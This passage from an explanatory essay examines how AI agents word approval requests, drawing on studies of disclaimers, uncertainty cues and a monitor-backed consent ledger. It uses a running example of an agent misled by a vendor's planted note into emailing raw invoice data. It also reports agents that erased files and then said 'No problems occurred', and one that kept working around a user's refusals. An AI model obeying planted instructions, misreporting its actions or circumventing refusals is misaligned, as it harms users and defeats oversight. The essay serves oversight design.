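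One group saw plain advice, a second saw the same advice with a closing reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted. A fourth group saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it. The table shows what participants did with advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer. The last two columns are calculated from these figures using the usual formulas.

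| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | −0.06 |

Highlighting mostly made people more willing to reject advice, both right and wrong. The disclaimer was the only aid that significantly improved how well people distinguished right advice from wrong (p = 0.04). This is surprising because the same sentence accompanied every piece of advice, so it could not help people identify the wrong advice directly. The disclaimer might have encouraged people to read more critically, though they spent hardly any more time on the advice.

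The result could also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues tested the same measure twelve times, counting three ways of scoring the bean estimates, and no aid improved it for the beans. A constant "Verify" label made no difference in Skitka's flight simulator experiment, which is another reason for caution. All three of Bo and colleagues' aids also made the advice seem less helpful.

On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after they made the right one. With the disclaimer, their confidence rose less when they followed wrong advice than when they followed right advice. If that result holds up, a disclaimer could leave people with some useful doubt even when it doesn't change their decision.

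### What users do in real conversations

Experiments tell people to judge an answer, but ordinary users can continue without judging it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from real conversations. In 368,644 of these, the user was responding to something that could be checked. A language model classified each reply as accepting the answer, checking it (as in "What is your source?") or challenging it with a correction or objection. Users checked or challenged the answer 28.7% of the time.

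After answers that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. Uncertainty was the only cue associated with a statistically clear rise in checking relative to challenging. The rise was small overall but reached 26% in conversations about technical problems. Suggestions to verify an answer were associated with almost equal increases in checking and challenging.

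These associations can't show that doubtful wording makes people check. A difficult question may lead the chatbot to express doubt and also lead the user to ask for evidence, whatever words the chatbot uses. Biswas and Lin controlled for the broad topic and the length of the answer, but not for how difficult or important each question was. Links, for example, accompanied much more checking and challenging, but this may be because chatbots provide them to users who are already sceptical. The cues also tend to appear together, so their separate effects are hard to isolate.

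Conversation records also miss some checking. A user who opened a link or searched the web, found that the answer was right and moved on without mentioning it would count as accepting the answer. If expressions of doubt send people to outside sources, as Kim and colleagues' participants reported, the records would understate their effect.

The study is more informative about what chatbots provide. About 31.9% of answers referred to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. The method for detecting such references was imperfect, and Biswas and Lin estimate that the true ratio of answers with these references to answers with web addresses is between 10 and 20 to one. "According to the official notice" is reassurance language if the user can't see the notice, and it could just as easily appear in an agent's approval request.

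### When a warning reassures

A warning can make people feel safer because it suggests that someone is watching for danger. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of 303 people using AI agents, found that security warnings often raised trust in the agent. People who take a warning as evidence of good safeguards may examine the next request less closely, especially if it comes without a warning.

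Expressing doubt about some answers might also make the others more convincing. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants thought that the search engine expressed uncertainty to seem thoughtful or protect its credibility. One said they had assumed it was "correct most of the time" when it seemed confident.

Overall, the results don't show that doubt on some answers made people less wary of the rest. People who saw impersonal doubt on some answers rejected 32.8% of the wrong answers that came without it, almost the same as the 33.0% in the group that never saw doubt. The group that saw first-person doubt rejected more of the wrong answers that came without it. But the participants who saw doubt saw it on half of the answers, and a warning that rarely appears may lead people to assume that everything else is safe.

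Greater trust can be justified, since a system with real safeguards deserves more of it than one without. To find out whether warnings reduce vigilance, researchers would need to compare a system that sometimes warns with one that never does, and measure how often users of each approve risky actions that carry no warning. Measuring only the requests with warnings would miss any drop in vigilance on the rest.

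### When doubt becomes routine

A strong objection to all these measures is that people will get used to them. Kim and colleagues' participants saw eight answers each and Bo and colleagues' saw four pieces of advice, too few to show whether the effects last. If an agent began every request with "I'm not sure, but", people would probably get used to the phrase and ignore it as easily as "Nearly done!". They may also learn from experience that the doubt means nothing. *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* makes a related argument, that repeated signals of uncertainty shape people's general policies about when to accept a system's output and when to verify it.

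Forced pauses also slow users down, since waiting 30 seconds for each of 50 approval requests would take 25 minutes. Some users would do something else during the wait, and others would switch off approval requests, as some Claude Code users already do.

One answer is to use these measures rarely and only where the risk is higher. Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only when error rates are particularly high. An invented example illustrates the possible benefit. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are risky and would each cause a $500 loss. A check costs $3 and reveals 80% of problems. A warning appears on eight of the risky requests and 50 of the harmless ones.

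| What the user checks | Cost of checking | Average loss from missed problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Every request | $3,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Only requests with a warning | $174 | $1,800 | $1,974 |

About 14% of the requests with a warning are risky, compared with 0.2% of the others. Checking is therefore worth about $55 when there is a warning and less than $1 when there isn't. If the same 58 warnings appeared at random, 1% of requests would be risky with or without a warning, and users would be right to ignore the warnings.

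The example depends on warnings catching most risky requests. Two still go through without a warning, and if each would cause a $5 million loss instead of $500, checking only the requests with warnings would be a poor policy. Someone trying to misuse the agent may also look for actions that don't trigger a warning.

An agent's own doubt may be a poor basis for these warnings. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that language models are often overconfident, and an agent that has mistaken a vendor's planted note for a real instruction may have no doubt. It would ask to send report.csv as confidently as it would ask to send the totals. Separate software could compare the file with the user's original instruction and warn the user even if the agent hadn't noticed its mistake.

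## How to word an approval request

Software that compares a file with the user's original instruction could also show that comparison in the approval request. Hossain and colleagues built a display like this, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, and published an experiment with it in November 2026. The experiment varied which facts people saw and how the screen arranged them, but it didn't vary reassurance. Unlike the studies of chatbots and phone permissions, it used agents' approval requests and counted how many harmful ones people approved.

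The ledger is for harm that can't be seen in any single action, which Hossain and colleagues call a cumulative violation. In the invoice example, the recipient and the file name both look ordinary. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

### From a short description to a stated consequence

The 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, with 20 people using each of four displays. The requests came from jobs of up to 12 steps involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing.

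One group saw only a short description of the action. Another also saw its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The log group saw those details, the user's original restrictions and a chronological list of the agent's steps. The ledger group saw the same facts as the log group, but the screen linked the relevant steps and showed their combined consequence. The table's d′ and c values come from each group's pooled decisions.

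| Display | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | d′ | c | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the short description. With the exact details alone, it was 11.7 points lower, about half as much. Those details are easy to show because the software needs them to carry out the action. But with only 20 people per display, the 11.7-point drop could be due to chance. Treating every decision as independent gives a 95% interval from a 24-point drop to a 1-point rise, and the real uncertainty is greater because each person made 12 decisions.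 The same rough method gives an interval of 10 to 35 points for the drop with the log.

It is uncertain whether the ledger reduces unsafe approvals more than the log does. The adjusted difference was −7.9 points (95% interval −19.7 to 3.8), so the ledger could be much better than the log or slightly worse. Hossain and colleagues also didn't preregister their analysis. The evidence that the ledger saves time is somewhat stronger. Decisions took about 5.4 seconds less with the ledger than with the log (95% interval 0.1 to 11.0), presumably because people had less to piece together.

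With each fuller display, d′ rose and c fell, so people were better at telling risky actions from safe ones and also more willing to deny requests. These figures are approximate because they come from pooled data.

The ledger seemed to help most in 12-step jobs, where a log is hardest to follow. In those jobs, people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each display. A short statement may leave out too much when data has passed through several files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest adding a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. These groups of requests are small and overlap, so the pattern is only a starting point for further research.

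### The four principles behind the ledger

The ledger screen opens with the user's restriction, word for word. Someone who typed "summary totals only" an hour ago may remember only that the auditor was supposed to get a report. The monitor behind the screen, which traces where each file's contents came from, also uses the restriction. When Hossain and colleagues stopped the monitor from comparing actions with the user's restrictions, it detected 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. A general warning about sensitive actions is therefore a poor substitute for the user's specific restriction.

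The screen also shows the exact action, using details the monitor recorded rather than the agent's paraphrase. The system checks again if any detail changes after the user's review. Otherwise, a user could approve one file and the agent could send another.

The consequence appears directly above the buttons. In the invoice example, it begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and then states that sending the email would transfer the file to the approved auditor. The wording doesn't label this a violation, so the user still has to compare the consequence with the restriction at the top.

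Finally, users must be able to check every claim, so the screen highlights the recorded steps behind the consequence and lets the user open them.

The ledger group saw all of this together, so the experiment can't show how much each principle contributed. Only the exact details were added by themselves in a separate display.

### Commands and their effects

Exact details don't help much if the user can't work out what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which attributes some file mishaps to uninformative prompts, gives an example from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. The approval prompt displayed a script that tested whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. A single line could have explained that the script would change one word in one file. The prompt also offered to stop asking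 about "sed -i", a command for editing files in place. A user who accepted would have lost the chance to review later edits made with that command.

The paper's 290 public reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent programs. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the mishaps caused some permanent loss, and only 31% were easy to reverse. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. People are more likely to post about a disaster than an ordinary working day, so these figures describe only mishaps that became public and don't show how often agents cause them.

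One way to show a command's effects is to run it without making its changes permanent. YoloFS, a file system, holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts or discards them. The user can then review a list of files that the agent changed, deleted or renamed, instead of predicting what a script will do. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents used this information to notice and undo the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user. The tests did not measure whether people would spot a harmful change in the list.

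YoloFS can't take back a password that an agent has already read, so it requests approval before the agent opens sensitive files. Sending confidential data to an auditor can't be undone either, so that approval request also has to describe the effect in advance.

Some agents explain commands on request. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), pressing Ctrl+E at some prompts brings up an explanation of the command and its risk. But few people may press the key, just as few Chrome users clicked for help with certificate warnings. The handbook also lists the right questions to ask before approving a command, including which files or accounts it touches and whether anyone can reverse it. If the request already answers these questions, the user doesn't have to be suspicious enough to ask them.

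### Rewriting a reassuring request

Here again is the reassuring request from the invoice example:

> Nearly done! I'd just like to send report.csv to the auditor so they have everything they need for the review. You approved an email to the same address this morning. Shall I go ahead?

An informative version might read:

> Email raw invoice rows to the external auditor?
>
> Your instruction: "Send the external auditor summary totals only."
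>
> Action: send report.csv to the external auditor by email.
>
> Result: the auditor receives the raw rows from 46 supplier invoices. The first three rows appear below.
>
> Changed since your last approval: this morning's email to this address had no attachment.
>
> Can't be undone: nobody can recall the file once it is sent.
>
> Unknown: why the agent copied the raw rows. It had just read a note from a vendor.
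>
> Send / Don't send / Don't send raw invoice rows to anyone

The details are invented. The evidence for the changes varies a good deal.

| In the reassuring request | In the informative request | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Nearly done!", "just" and "Shall I go ahead?" | Nothing | Inference from chatbots and consent dialogs, where the results conflict |
| "so they have everything they need for the review" | The user's instruction and the exact action | Experiment on agents' requests |
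| Nothing | The result | Experiment on agents' requests, but the added benefit over a log is uncertain |
| "You approved an email to the same address this morning" | What has changed since then | Inference |
| Nothing | What can't be undone | Inference from what practitioners say they consider |
| Nothing | What is unknown | Inference, partly from experiments with chatbots |
| A single yes-or-no question | A way to rule out the whole approach | Inference from interviews |

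"Nearly done!" takes up space in an agent's request without helping the user decide, which is a reason to delete it. No experiment shows that deleting it would lead people to stop more risky actions. Deleting it is also not enough, because the prompts in Yan's experiment described each action without recommending approval, and people still approved many actions that went beyond the task.

A line about what has changed since an earlier approval still mentions that approval, but it also includes the difference that a simple reminder leaves out. To write this line, the software needs a record of what the user saw and approved. If nothing has changed, the software can state that in the request and link to the earlier one, and the user may reasonably spend less time on it.

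People who approve agents' requests care whether an action can be reversed. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they were less likely to let an agent delete files. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable. The paper recommends that prompts show whether and how the user can reverse an action. A deletion prompt might include the line "You can restore this folder from the backup made at 9:00". This evidence is self-reported, and nobody has tested whether such a line changes what people approve.

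Unlike a general expression of doubt such as "I'm not sure, but", the line about what is unknown names a gap the user may be able to fill. A user who sees that the agent had just read a vendor's note can open it or ask a colleague whether anyone requested the rows. The monitor Hossain and colleagues built can supply part of this line, since it reports "unknown" when its record is incomplete instead of treating the action as safe. It could show that the agent read the note before copying the rows, but not that the agent copied them because of the note.

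Software that records the agent's actions should fill in these lines where it can, because an agent misled by the note would see nothing unusual to report.

The wording of a request's title matters because many people won't read the rest. In the same survey of practitioners, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, 31.8% said they check which file the request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. Someone who skims is given more reason to stop by "Email raw invoice rows" than by "Send report.csv".

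The extra button addresses a problem that one interviewee described. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new method respected the refusals. "Don't send" blocks only one email, so an agent that is still trying to finish the job might upload the same rows to a shared folder. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an approach. The button works only if software enforces the user's choice, because an agent may ignore an instruction.

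### When a clear summary lulls people

A confident statement of consequences could itself become reassurance. If the statement is usually right, people may stop looking at the evidence, and so approve a harmful action when the statement leaves out the harm. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their experiment couldn't measure it because participants saw only correct statements.

A separate test of the monitor gives some idea of how often a statement might be wrong. In 120 cases with a violation, the monitor detected 107, reported "unknown" in six and missed seven. Suppose users approve every unsafe request whose violation the monitor misses, and approve the rest at the ledger group's rate of 24.2%. They would then approve 28.6% of unsafe requests overall, still below the log group's 32.5%. The advantage would disappear if the monitor missed more than about 11% of violations.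 This calculation assumes that the measured difference between the ledger and the log, which is uncertain, is accurate, and that the log is complete.

Incomplete records are a more serious problem. When the monitor received only part of the record of the agent's actions, it detected 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. Many ordinary programs don't keep a full record of where a file's contents came from. A developer who adds a consequence statement to such a program may give users more confidence than the record justifies.

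The evidence on people's confidence is mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer display made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Hossain and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right. The score was 0.143 with the ledger and 0.164 with the log. Lower is better, so the ledger group's confidence was a slightly better guide to their accuracy, although they had no wrong statements to be overconfident about.

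The screen design can reduce the risk. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspected that green ticks based on the agent's own account had encouraged confidence, so a request can leave out ticks and words such as "safe". It can also show the first rows of the file, so that users don't need to follow a link. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing whether users still check by occasionally planting a known error and seeing who catches it. They acknowledge that an employer could also use such tests to monitor staff for other purposes.

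### Longer requests take longer to read

The median decision took about 17 seconds longer with the ledger than with the short description. For someone who receives 50 requests a day, that means spending roughly 28 minutes on them instead of 14. People also rated the workload higher with the ledger, at 43.0 on average compared with 27.3 for the short description. If every request were this long, many users would stop reading them or switch them off.

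Whether the extra 17 seconds of reading are worthwhile depends mainly on how often requests are harmful. Suppose a user's time costs $60 an hour and a harmful action causes a loss of $500. The extra reading then costs 28 cents per request. Reducing the unsafe approval rate from 55.0% to 24.2% prevents an average loss of $1.54 per request if 1% of requests are harmful, but less than two cents if one in 10,000 is. The break-even point is about one in 550. This assumes that people would respond to rare harmful requests as they did in the experiment, where half the requests were harmful. They would probably catch a smaller share.

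The better response to this objection is to ask less often and give more information each time. Michael and Roesner found that four of the five commercial agents they tested sometimes relied on frequent requests. If software can easily reverse an action, the user can review it afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work, then showing the user all the changes together. In 112 routine tasks, agents that held changes for later review succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

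Automated checks can also remove the need for some approval requests. When Hossain and colleagues had their monitor block every action it flagged or couldn't assess, the number of runs with an executed harmful action fell from 52 of 120 to 6 for one small model and from 58 to 7 for another. Completed harmless jobs fell from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106, respectively. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing, so that people can focus on the cases software can't decide.

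### Needless refusals

Some reassurance is true and useful. A user who sees "delete the build folder" may refuse because the command looks dangerous, even though rebuilding the project would recreate everything in it. Players in the approval game often refused a command like this, and a sentence explaining that the files were replaceable might have helped them.

More information can also increase needless refusals, which were somewhat more common with the ledger than with the short description. If the rates in the experiment held for 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, the ledger would stop about three more harmful actions and cause about 58 more needless refusals. Those extra refusals are worth accepting to prevent leaks of a company's accounts, but not to prevent misnamed files.

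*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a sharper version of this trade-off when language models, not people, reviewed another model's work. Giving the reviewers a detailed account reduced missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of correct and flawed items, the detailed account was worthwhile only if a missed error was at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points. People may respond differently, but this result is a reason to tie each fact in a request to the decision it concerns.

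A fact that shows why an action is harmless reduces needless refusals without making people readier to approve everything, provided the user can check it. "Nearly done!" or a vague purpose would reduce refusals only by making people less careful about all requests, so the objection doesn't justify either. For the build folder, the request could read "These 214 files came from your last build, and the next build will recreate them", with the list of files below. If report.csv really contained only totals, the result line would include that fact and the preview would show one total per supplier.

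A refusal also disrupts the work less when the user can suggest an alternative. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, the fastest way forward is often to deny the request and propose a safer option in a comment. In the invoice example, the user could write "Send the totals instead", which would prevent the leak and still let the agent finish the job.

### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

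The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The current text of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the systems' output. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

These requirements don't apply yet. The EU's amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, applies them from December 2, 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by product safety law. Systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. Many agents that ask to send an email or edit a file won't count as high-risk.

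*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming the bias in the Act. The Act asks providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but awareness may not change behaviour much. In Skitka's flight simulator, telling people they must verify the automated aid's advice made no difference to their errors, although training them about those errors reduced one kind. Adding a notice about automation bias to a reassuring approval request might therefore make users more aware of the problem without helping them notice the raw invoice rows.

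The opening paragraph of Article 14 is more relevant to wording because it requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The article doesn't mention reassurance language or specify what an approval request must contain, so providers would have to show by other means that their requests let people catch mistakes.
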